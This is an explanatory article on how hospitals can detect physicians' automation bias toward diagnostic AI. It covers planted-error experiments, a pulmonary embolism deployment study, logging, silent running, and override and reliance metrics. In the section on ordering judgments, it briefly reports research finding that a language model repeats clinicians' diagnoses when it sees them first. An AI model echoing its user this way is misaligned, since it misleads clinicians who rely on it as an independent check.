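# Monitoring clinical AI in hospitals for automation bias

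## What automation bias is and why accuracy checks do not reveal it

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to support diagnosis. In radiology, software marks suspected tumors on mammograms and suspected blood clots on lung scans. Software can also point out possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Language models such as ChatGPT suggest diagnoses from a written description of a patient. With few exceptions, a physician makes the final decision, and the hospital relies on that physician to catch the software's mistakes.

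Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with too little checking, so that its errors become the user's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues: the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers both omission errors, in which the physician misses a finding that the AI did not flag, and commission errors, in which the physician follows an incorrect AI output.

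Both kinds occur outside radiology. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports omission errors in an experiment where participants used software that warns of prescribing errors. When the software failed to warn them, they missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no warnings. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, summarizes a study of electrocardiograms that found commission errors. Clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

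To define the terms used to count such errors, suppose that 1,000 patients have a chest scan and 100 of them have a clot in the lungs. The prevalence, or share of patients who have the disease, is 10%. The AI flags 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 90%. The 10 it does not flag are false negatives, or AI misses. Of the 900 patients without a clot, the AI leaves 810 unflagged, so its specificity, the share of patients without the disease it leaves unflagged, is also 90%. The other 90 are false alarms. Physicians can commit omission errors on the 10 misses and commission errors on the 90 false alarms.

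All of these counts depend on a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of what each patient had. This evidence may come from pathology, follow-up or a panel of experts.

### Where the AI enters the physician's work

Some software changes the order in which physicians read their cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes one such platform for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays a bright orange alert. The other scans get a grey mark and no priority. This makes errors of omission more likely, because a radiologist who opens a grey-marked scan already has a reason to expect no clot. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine's advice is that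 a case is normal. A scan with a clot that the AI missed also waits behind the flagged scans, and the delay can do harm even if the radiologist then reads the scan perfectly. The platform also overlays a heat map on the suspicious region, which can lead to some errors of commission.

Other systems show their output while the physician reads, which makes both errors possible. A wrong mark or category can sway the physician, who may also pay less attention to an unmarked region than they would without the software. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, breast-screening readers' median sensitivity on cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

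The AI can also run after a first reading. In *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022), radiologists labeled each X-ray on their own. The software then compared its predictions with their labels and flagged some X-rays for a second look, and a remote radiologist accepted or rejected each flag. The software's output cannot influence a first reading that has already been recorded. The main remaining risk is an error of commission, in which someone drops a correct first reading in favor of a wrong flag. Errors of omission are still conceivable if radiologists read less carefully because they expect the software to catch what they miss.

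Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recommend that clinicians who work with language models make their own judgment before the model does or in parallel with it. The order also affects the model, which is a poor independent check on a clinician's answer it has already seen. The paper cites an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial, in which the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first.

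### Experiments with planted errors

In the best-known radiology experiment on automation bias, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The category guides the patient's next steps but is not itself a diagnosis. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting categories to them. Every suggestion was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the supposed AI a good record, but the experimenters made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

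| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most senior group got fewer than half of these cases right. Its members had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

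The table does not show how much harm an AI does in a clinic. It compares readings made with right and wrong suggestions, without unaided readings as a baseline, so the gap includes any help the right suggestions gave. The system was simulated, and as Sánchez points out, no clinical decisions depended on the readings. Most important, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use.

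In a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi and colleagues asked whether training protects physicians from automation bias. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the investigators had inserted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

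Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Scores for the single most likely diagnosis were 90.5% and 76.1%. Trained physicians who were free to ignore the model were therefore still less accurate when its advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. The cases were also fictitious, and the flawed advice was seriously wrong half the time, more often than a hospital would knowingly accept. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than it might seem because the investigators wrote the errors themselves.

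In a larger experiment with similar results, Jabbour and colleagues showed short case descriptions to 572 clinicians in 13 US states. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73% and fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Explanations of those predictions did not help to a statistically significant degree.

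Because the experiments plant errors at a high rate, they show much more harm per thousand patients than an AI that is rarely wrong would cause. The effect of each single error is harder to predict. Participants who see several bad suggestions in an hour may become suspicious, in which case the experiment understates the effect of a rare error in practice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* offers some support for this concern: people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. These conditions are common on an evening in a radiology department with good software. The experiments establish that automation bias exists, but they give little idea of its size in any particular hospital.

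### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients, with and without an AI's estimates of the probability of disease. Measured against the averaged judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

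To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with those that a correct use of both sources would give. Simplified, their model is:

log(odds of disease with AI) = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds of disease without AI)

The strength of the evidence is the logarithm of how many times more common such an AI output is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. Someone who combines the two sources correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. If *b* is larger than *d*, the person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own reading, and if *b* is smaller, too little, which the researchers call automation neglect.

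For example, a radiologist might put the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then see an AI output that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, the correct odds become 1 to 1, a chance of 50%. With *d* at 1, her estimate would rise to only 33% if *b* were 0.5, and to 67% if *b* were 1.5.

In the model that fitted the data best, *b* was smaller than *d*, which means the radiologists underweighted the AI. They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came from the same X-ray, so they counted the shared evidence twice. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and worsened it when the AI was uncertain.

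This result is compatible with the experiments with planted errors. The weight *b* describes how radiologists respond across all cases, most of which the AI gets roughly right, and a group can be too cautious on average while still following the AI in some cases where it is wrong. The conditions also differed. Agarwal and colleagues showed their participants probabilities, after giving them performance figures for the AI and fifty example cases, whereas the mammography readers saw a single suggested category, after ten suggestions that were all correct.

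Under-reliance, or rejecting the AI when it is right, is also a failure. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which it was more common than over-reliance. The way a hospital displays the output can also change physicians' behavior. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians and planted errors, those who saw accuracy cues and a traffic-light rating beside the advice scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone. A hospital therefore has to measure its own physicians' reliance rather than take it from the literature. They could rely on the AI too much or too little, and their reliance may well differ between two departments that use the same product.

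### What an accuracy check leaves out

Comparing the AI's outputs with the reference standard is the most natural check, and it is worth doing. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that ran in hundreds of US hospitals before any independent evaluation, and then turned out to have a sensitivity of 33%. But accuracy does not measure how much physicians rely on the AI, because it would be the same whether they ignored every output or copied every output. It also does not show whether physicians can make up for the AI's errors. Amoei and colleagues describe two models that are both 90% accurate, where the first makes its errors on cases that clinicians also get wrong and the second is right on cases that clinicians miss.

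A more careful hospital that checks the accuracy of physicians and AI together can still be misled, as the 1,000 scans from the earlier example show. Suppose that before the physicians could see the AI's output, they found 78 of the 90 clots that the AI flags and 7 of the 10 that it misses, for a total of 85 out of 100. Once they can see the output, they find 87 of the 90 but only 2 of the 10. Their sensitivity has risen from 85% to 89%, so the hospital would call the project a success. But their detection rate on the clots that the AI misses has fallen from 70% to 20%, and five patients whose clots they would have found before now go undiagnosed.

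In this example the trade is worth making, since the physicians find four more clots overall. But the gain depends on the AI staying as good as it was, because the physicians already rely on it. The overall figure does not show this reliance. If a new scanner or a software update reduced the AI's sensitivity to 70% and the physicians kept relying on it as before, they would find about 74 of the 100 clots, well below the 85 they found without AI.

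The team's overall accuracy is even less informative when disease is rare. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening that Sánchez summarizes, readers with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. At that prevalence, a reader who called every mammogram normal would be right about 99% of the time. The increase in detection is good evidence that AI support can benefit patients, but it is an average over all cancers and does not by itself show whether readers did worse on the cancers the AI missed.

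To find such a loss, the hospital has to measure physicians' performance separately on the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong. It can do so only if it has kept the AI's original output for every case, including those in which the AI flagged nothing.

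## What to record before and after the AI is switched on

To measure reliance on the AI, the hospital has to record each output, when the physician saw it, what the physician concluded and what the patient turned out to have. The table lists the minimum record for each case.

| Field | What the hospital cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| AI output and score | Separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, or compare responses to confident and borderline outputs |
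| Software version | Tell a change in the physicians from a change in the AI |
| Time the output appeared | Tell whether the physician could have seen it before forming an opinion |
| Whether and when the physician opened it | Tell physicians who followed the AI from physicians who agreed without looking |
| Physician's first judgment, if taken | See whether the physician changed their mind after seeing the output |
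| Final report | Count overrides and physician misses |
| Reader's coded identity | Tell a shift across the department from a change in who is reading |
| Later outcome | Decide who was right in a disagreement, and find shared misses |

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record with nine fields for each run of a model. The fields cover most of this list, including the model version, the user, the output and the outcome. There is no field for the physician's judgment before seeing the output, so a hospital would have to add one. The logging software opens a record as soon as the model starts, so the run is logged even if the model then fails, and it can add the outcome once it is known.

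Records should include scans on which the AI failed to produce a prediction. In the pulmonary embolism study, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had AI predictions for only 85.6% of the scans made after rollout. If an AI tends to fail on blurred or unusual scans, the scans with predictions will be easier than the rest, and analysing only those will make both the AI and the physicians look better than they are.

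The hospital should record the model's risk score even if physicians see only a flag. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues logged the predictions of a model that warns intensive-care staff of circulatory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22. The falling scores reflected old data rather than recovery, but a clinician could easily find them reassuring. A log of alarms alone would not have shown that the scores were falling.

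Display times can also correct assumptions about when radiologists learn of a flag. In the pulmonary embolism study, 99.7% of alerts for the median radiologist arrived after the scan was open, even though one would expect the reordered queue to reveal the flag beforehand.

Running the AI again later is a poor substitute for storing its output, especially with language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. In a San Diego deployment that Noori and colleagues logged, a language model answered the same questions about each patient's record several times, and its answers varied for about one in six combinations of patient and question.

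### Silent running before rollout

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, physicians found 7 of the 10 clots that the AI misses before they could see its output. A hospital can obtain that figure only if it knows which clots the AI would have missed at a time when nobody was using it. Silent running provides this baseline:

1. The hospital and the vendor lock the software version, the threshold for a flag and all other settings that physicians will use at rollout.
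2. The hospital selects every eligible case from a period before rollout, either from the archive or as the cases arrive. Hand-picked cases would distort the baseline.
3. Software sends copies of the images to the AI and stores the output, score and version in a database that the reading software cannot reach. Staff also switch off alerts and queue changes, because a reordered queue reveals the result.
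4. Physicians read and treat as usual, without access to the output.
5. Once outcomes are known, analysts link the outputs to the reports and the reference standard. They count how many diseased patients the physicians found among those the AI flagged, and how many among those it missed.

If the hospital runs the AI on current patients but hides its results from the clinicians reading the cases, it has to decide in advance what happens when the AI flags a disease that the signed report does not mention. Someone who is not reading the cases can review these flags after the report is signed, which protects the patient without influencing the original reading.

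*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British system that ran without showing its outputs to radiologists or other clinicians. The evaluators reviewed the outputs afterward. Because patients' care did not change, hospital governance teams could approve the project as a service evaluation.

The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, outlines a similar audit for software that detects a collapsed lung, first with the output hidden and then in live use. Its measure for the hidden phase is the share of confirmed cases that the AI flagged but that were missing from the report, which shows how much the AI could help. To monitor automation bias, the hospital needs to use the same data to count the cases that the physicians found and the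 AI missed.

Silent running cannot measure reliance directly, because nobody sees the AI's output. It also cannot establish savings in workload or reporting time, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that there are no formal guidelines for silent evaluations in healthcare. A research collaboration called Project CANAIRI is working on some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

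A hospital that skipped this step can try to run the AI on old cases later, but it may run into several problems. The vendor may have replaced the version that physicians used at rollout. Running the new version on old cases gives a valid baseline for that version but does not explain what happened under the old one. If the vendor has since trained the software on the hospital's own images, its results on those images will overstate its accuracy. The archive may hold only compressed images or may lack the thin slices that the AI analyzes. The vendor also has to permit the run and may charge for every scan.

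In the pulmonary embolism study, the vendor supplied predictions only for scans made after rollout, so there is no record of what the AI would have flagged on the 54,150 earlier scans. Without that baseline, nobody can tell from these data alone whether radiologists' performance on cases the AI misses changed once they could see its output.

### Obtaining the physician's own judgment

After rollout, the hospital may also want to know what a physician would have concluded in a particular case without the AI. The most direct method is to have the physician record a judgment before seeing the AI's output, as Amoei and colleagues propose for every case.

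A veterinary study provides some evidence on how much time it adds to record a judgment before seeing the AI's output. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after entering provisional answers. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. However, with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed an extra half minute, and both groups had to fill in the same long form anyway. A hospital radiologist normally dictates a single report, so recording a first judgment is an additional step. A single click for "clot", "no clot" or "unsure" would keep it short.

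The larger problem is that asking for a first judgment changes the behavior the hospital wants to measure. Radiologists who had already entered an answer reported 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. They agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, and they changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. This reluctance may protect patients from automation bias, but the AI in this experiment was more accurate than the radiologists, so they also failed to use good advice. The first judgment is also not independent if a colored mark or the queue order has already revealed the AI's result.

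The hospital can instead have physicians read a random sample of cases without the AI. This adds no reading time if the software withholds its output, but those patients lose any benefit the AI brings. That is hard to justify for an urgent condition such as pulmonary embolism, unless the output appears as soon as the physician has drafted the report. Physicians may also read more carefully when they notice that the output is missing. A second physician could read the sample without the AI while the first uses it as usual, which avoids the risk to patients but requires a full extra reading per case.

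Such samples contain few informative cases. If a department reads 10,000 scans a year and withholds the AI's output for 5% of them, the sample has 500 scans and, at a prevalence of 10%, about 50 clots. An AI with a sensitivity of 90% would miss only about five of them.

A hospital that does not record physicians' independent judgments adds no expense and disrupts no one's work, but when a report matches the AI's output, it cannot tell whether the physician reached the conclusion alone or deferred to the software. It has to rely on the baseline from silent running, which supports comparisons between groups of cases but does not explain any single case.

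A reasonable compromise is to ask for a first judgment in a random tenth of cases. The hospital can also compare the final reports in these cases with the rest to estimate how much the request itself changes physicians' decisions.

### Joining the data

The information for one case usually sits in several systems. The image archive holds the images and often a log of who opened them. The health record contains orders, later diagnoses and outcomes. The vendor's logs contain the AI's outputs and sometimes the physician's clicks. The diagnosis is in the free text of the report. The safest way to link these records is by accession number, which identifies a single imaging examination. Linking by patient and date can mismatch records when a patient has two scans on the same day.

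Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues linked the hospital system's health records, the vendor's data and national registries of healthcare providers. The vendor supplied the times at which radiologists opened scans, began drafts and signed reports, and the researchers did not use the image archive. They selected scans using three order codes for suspected pulmonary embolism, which excluded clots that radiologists happened to find on other chest scans. They used language-processing software to extract the diagnoses from the reports.

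The same radiologist could appear under different names in different systems, so the researchers first matched exact identification numbers, then accepted names that were at least 85% similar, and used a language model for the difficult cases. They found 889 combinations of name and identifier belonging to 843 people. A hospital can avoid most of this work if the AI software uses the hospital's own login. Getting the matches right is worth the effort because a wrong match would attribute one physician's decisions to another. Even correctly matched and coded identities raise privacy problems.

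### Common failures in the data

The clocks on the vendor's server and the hospital's systems may differ. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had to exclude negative durations, in which the diagnosis apparently came before the order. Such errors are easy to spot, but a clock that is five minutes off can do more damage, because it can make a report drafted before the AI output appeared look as if the physician wrote it afterward. The hospital should synchronize all the clocks and send a test case through the whole system to check the recorded times. It should also look for suspiciously uniform values. In the pulmonary embolism data, every recorded hover over an AI image lasted one minute, which presumably reflects how the software stored the time.

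Trainees often draft reports that a senior physician then corrects and signs. If a trainee copies the AI's error and the senior physician fixes it, the signed report looks like a sound independent reading and hides the trainee's over-reliance. The hospital therefore needs to keep both the draft and the final version, with the author and time of each. The health records in the pulmonary embolism study identify both the preliminary and the signing radiologist. This can be harder outside radiology. Noori and colleagues note that attributing the use of an AI to one clinician is less straightforward when a team cares for an inpatient.

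Extracting findings from report text also introduces errors. A simple search for "pneumothorax" also finds "no pneumothorax", and phrases such as "cannot exclude" are hard to classify. Even small error rates matter because disagreements are rare. In the pulmonary embolism study, the radiologists and the AI disagreed on about 3.3% of scans. If software misread 1% of the reports in such a dataset, its mistakes would account for more than a quarter of the apparent disagreements.

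The Royal College of Radiologists recommends manual review for calculating sensitivity and specificity, but considers full review unnecessary for tracking changes over time, as long as the method stays the same. That condition can fail at rollout if the new report template includes a line with the AI's result, because the extraction software may record that line as the radiologist's opinion. It is sensible to check all apparent disagreements by hand, along with a random sample of agreements from before and after rollout.

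Unannounced software changes are harder to detect. Since October 2024, British regulations have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionizing radiation, with the current version and the year it was installed. The year is too coarse for this kind of monitoring, which needs the version recorded with each output. The hospital should also record the scanner's software and the AI's threshold, because the AI version alone may not show why the AI's output changed. The Royal College describes a breast-screening site where an upgrade of the mammography system's software tripled the AI's recall rate, so that it flagged nearly half of all studies. The AI was sensitive to changes in contrast and image processing, and the site had to set a new threshold.

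### What the purchase contract must secure

A hospital can capture some of the record without the vendor's cooperation. Noori and colleagues describe software that copies the data passing between the hospital's systems and the AI. The copies show what the AI sent, but probably not whether a physician opened it in the vendor's own viewer. The hospital needs the vendor's usage logs to find that out.

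Amoei and colleagues propose making the purchase conditional on access to logs, and they want buyers to demand the right to validate the AI silently. The Royal College suggests asking suppliers who is responsible for producing monitoring data when several companies are involved. This is a practical concern, because one company may make the AI while another runs the platform and holds the logs. Answers to such questions do not bind the supplier, and a vendor has more reason to make concessions before the sale than after it. The contract, including any separate contract for the platform, should therefore secure:

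- the output, score and exact version for every case, including failed runs and cases without a flag, in a format the hospital can export
- logs of when each output appeared and who opened it, with the hospital's own user identifiers
- written notice before any change to the version, threshold or settings, early enough to run the new version silently first
- permission to run the locked version on archived cases at an agreed price, and access to the old version for a fixed period after an update
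- the right to keep and analyze these data after the contract ends

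## Agreement and override rates

Once the hospital can link the AI's outputs to the final reports, it can calculate how often the two match. This takes no reference standard, so the figures are available from the first day of use. The hospital should calculate agreement separately for the cases that the AI flags and those that it does not:

agreement on flagged cases = flagged cases in which the physician reports the disease ÷ all flagged cases

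agreement on unflagged cases = unflagged cases in which the physician reports no disease ÷ all unflagged cases

The override rate in each group is 100% minus the agreement rate. If physicians agree with 85% of flags, they override 15%. When a disease is rare, a single rate for all cases is uninformative because, like overall accuracy, it mostly reflects cases without the disease.

The hospital should plot both rates by month, show the number of cases behind each point, and mark every change of software version or threshold. A jump on the day of an update probably comes from the software. A slow decline in overrides under a single version is harder to explain and more likely to reflect a change in physicians' behavior.

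A hospital that knows from silent running how many flags are false can also learn from the level of the override rate. If 15% of flags are false, physicians who override only 5% must be accepting at least 10 false flags in every 100, and physicians who override 30% must be rejecting at least 15 true flags in every 100. But an override rate of 15% does not mean that physicians are rejecting the right flags.

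### Two physicians with the same agreement rate

Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, 85 of which show a clot, and two physicians each read all 100. Physician A accepts the 85 true flags and rejects the 15 false ones. Physician B accepts all 15 false flags but only 70 of the 85 true ones. Both agree with the AI 85% of the time, but only B is over-reliant, because B accepts the AI's flag every time it is wrong.

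To tell A and B apart, the hospital needs a reference standard for the flagged scans. It can then calculate:

over-reliance rate = wrong AI outputs that the physician follows ÷ all wrong AI outputs

On these flags, the rate is 0% for A and 100% for B. The under-reliance rate, the share of correct outputs that the physician rejects, is 0% for A and 18% for B.

Studies of reliance on AI often measure only accuracy, agreement or how often people switch their answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, excluded such studies. Of the 22 it kept, 20 involved novices, so hospitals have few published values to compare their physicians against.

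The over-reliance rate still combines two kinds of error. B may have accepted some of the false flags because of the AI, and others because B also thought there was a clot. Separating them requires the physician's first judgment, recorded before the AI's output appears. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues developed for this purpose:

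relative AI reliance = wrong first judgments that the physician corrects after seeing a correct AI output ÷ all cases in which the first judgment was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct first judgments that the physician keeps after seeing a wrong AI output ÷ all cases in which the first judgment was right and the AI was wrong

Ideally, both measures equal 1. Cases where the physician's first judgment already matches the AI's output do not count, because nobody can tell whether the physician relied on the AI or just agreed with it.

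To continue the example, suppose A at first missed 15 of the 85 clots and correctly saw no clot in all 15 scans with false flags. B at first missed 25 of the clots and was right about 12 of those 15 scans.

| Measure on the 100 flagged scans | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Over-reliance rate | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Relative AI reliance | 15 of 15 | 10 of 25 |
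| Relative self-reliance | 15 of 15 | 0 of 12 |

The AI changed B's mind in 12 of the 15 false diagnoses. B would probably have made the other three without it.

A hospital needs both relative measures, because physicians can do well on one and badly on the other. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 members of the public to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Each participant used two AIs, one of which suggested dengue too often because its training data contained far too many dengue cases. Half of the advice participants saw from each AI was wrong.

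Participants resisted the skewed AI's errors more often than the balanced AI's, but they ignored most of the skewed AI's useful advice. Their relative self-reliance averaged 0.75 with the skewed AI and 0.58 with the balanced one, while their relative AI reliance was 0.12 with the skewed AI and 0.55 with the balanced one.

As participants in the experiment worked with the skewed AI, they also chose dengue more and more often in their first judgments, before they had seen any advice about the patient. These participants were laypeople, but months of working with an AI could change physicians' unaided readings too. A first judgment recorded after rollout is therefore not equivalent to a reading from before rollout.

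Relative self-reliance also misses an important kind of automation bias because it counts only changes of mind. A radiologist who searches unflagged scans less carefully may never notice a clot, and so has no correct first judgment to abandon. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, list all eight combinations of right and wrong for the first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision. They associate complacency with the combination in which all three are wrong, which is a shared miss when the scan shows a clot. Neither relative measure includes this combination.

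### Agreement in the pulmonary embolism study

The pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues shows agreement rates in routine care. It covers 117,063 scans of 84,640 patients at eight sites of one academic health system, read by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. The three largest sites, which account for three quarters of the scans, introduced the AI in August and September 2019. The other five followed between July 2020 and July 2022.

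The researchers had AI predictions for 53,880 of the scans done after rollout. In every 1,000 of these scans, the AI and the radiologist both reported a clot in about 89 and both reported none in about 878. The AI alone reported a clot in 17, and the radiologist alone in 16. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of the cases it flagged and 97% of those it did not.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude from this gap that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. That may be true, but a similar gap would appear even if the radiologists never saw the AI's output. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 100 show a clot, and the AI flags 90 of those and 15 of the other scans. A radiologist working alone finds 90% of the clots and wrongly reports a clot in 1% of the other scans. If the AI and the radiologist make their errors independently, the radiologist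 will agree with about 77% of the flags and 98% of the negative results. Most unflagged scans have no clot, so two competent readers will agree on nearly all of them.

A hospital should compare its agreement rates with those from silent running, when the AI's flags were hidden from physicians. If physicians' reports matched 77% of the flags before rollout and 90% afterward, the increase is worth investigating. The pulmonary embolism study has no such baseline.

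The way the hospital averages the rates also matters. The 84% and 97% agreement rates count each radiologist equally. Counting each scan equally instead gives 83.7% and 98.2%. The difference is clearer in the override rate for unflagged scans. Radiologists reported a clot in 2.8% of these scans by the first method and 1.8% by the second.

The two methods give different results because a few radiologists read most of the scans. The busiest quarter of radiologists read 41,241 of the scans and reported a clot in 1.8% of those that the AI had not flagged. The least busy quarter read 300 scans in total and reported a clot in 5.3% of the unflagged ones. With so few scans, the higher rate may be due to chance, but those radiologists still count for a quarter of the average over radiologists.

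The rate by scan better describes what happens to patients, while the rate by radiologist better describes the typical radiologist if the hospital excludes those with few cases. The hospital should choose its methods in advance, because switching between them could look like a change in radiologists' behavior.

In the fifth year after rollout, the median radiologist rejected none of the AI's flags, while a radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread is due to chance, because a radiologist who rejects 15% of flags in the long run will reject none of the next ten about a fifth of the time.

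Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, while experience made no clear difference. Radiologists rejected more flags during the day (18.5%) than at night (15.4%), which would fit the idea that tired readers defer more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without a reference standard, none of these comparisons shows who was right, so a high rejection rate could reflect either skill or stubbornness.

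### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags over time

In the first year of the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly stabilized. Their override rate on unflagged scans stayed at 2–3% throughout. The pattern was the same among emergency scans alone, so the much higher share of scans from emergency departments after rollout does not explain the fall.

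Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations for the fall in overrides. The radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, in which case the fall is good news. They may have come to rely too much on the flags and stopped checking them properly. They may also have worried about liability, since a radiologist who wrongly rejects a flag leaves a record of having ignored a warning.

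The fall in the rejection rate could be good or bad. If 85% of the flags were true throughout, radiologists dismissed at least 15 real clots per 100 flags in the first year, when they rejected 30% of flags. When they later rejected only 12%, they accepted at least 3 false flags per 100. They could have gone from serious under-reliance to slight over-reliance, and patients would probably have been better off.

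Rejection rates could also have fallen without any change in the radiologists. If a smaller share of the flags were false in later years, the same radiologists would have had fewer reasons to reject them. The researchers say the vendor improved the interface but the core functionality remained consistent. They measure time from the first rollout in 2019, so sites that joined later could have lowered the average rejection rate even if each site's rate stayed constant.

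The diagnosis rate is weak evidence. The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans, so if the flags had stayed the same, accepting another 18 of every 100 flags would have added roughly two diagnoses per 100 scans. The researchers saw no discernible change in the share of scans with a diagnosed clot, but that share varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so an increase of two percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

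A hospital that sees the same fall in its own data can distinguish the explanations by looking at true and false flags separately:

| Explanation | Rejection of true flags | Rejection of false flags | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Falls | Stays high or rises | Physicians reject flags mainly where the AI is known to be weak |
| Over-reliance | Falls | Falls | Physicians drop correct first judgments and find fewer of the clots that the AI misses |
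| Fear of liability | Falls | Falls | First judgments still reject the flags, and reports contain more hedged wording |
| Different flags or sites | Stays the same within each site | Stays the same within each site | The share of flags that are true rises, or new sites join |

The hospital needs experts to review a sample of flagged scans, including flags that physicians accepted, to fill in the two middle columns. A review of only the disagreements would miss every false flag that a physician accepted.

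Over-reliance and fear of liability are hard to separate, because both lead physicians to accept more false flags. Unflagged scans may help distinguish them. An over-reliant physician may trust the absence of a flag, but one who fears a lawsuit has little reason to, because missing a clot could still lead to one.

The steady override rate of 2–3% on unflagged scans is mildly reassuring, since it shows no sign that radiologists increasingly deferred to negative results. But they could have started deferring as soon as the AI went live, and there are no predictions from before then to check this against. The rate also includes clots that radiologists reported by mistake, so it could stay level even if they found fewer real ones.

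Repeat scans seem to offer an easy way to find out whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI prediction, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. For only about 48 of these patients, the radiologist had originally reported a clot that the AI did not flag, and both reported no clot on 54% of the second scans. For only about 26, the radiologist had rejected an AI flag, and on the second scans both reported no clot in 65% of cases and a clot in 31%.

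Even with more patients, the repeat scans would not settle the question. Treatment can clear a clot within weeks, so a second scan without a clot does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong. When the radiologist and the AI had both reported a clot on the first scan, both reported one again on only 36% of second scans. New clots can also form after a correct negative reading.

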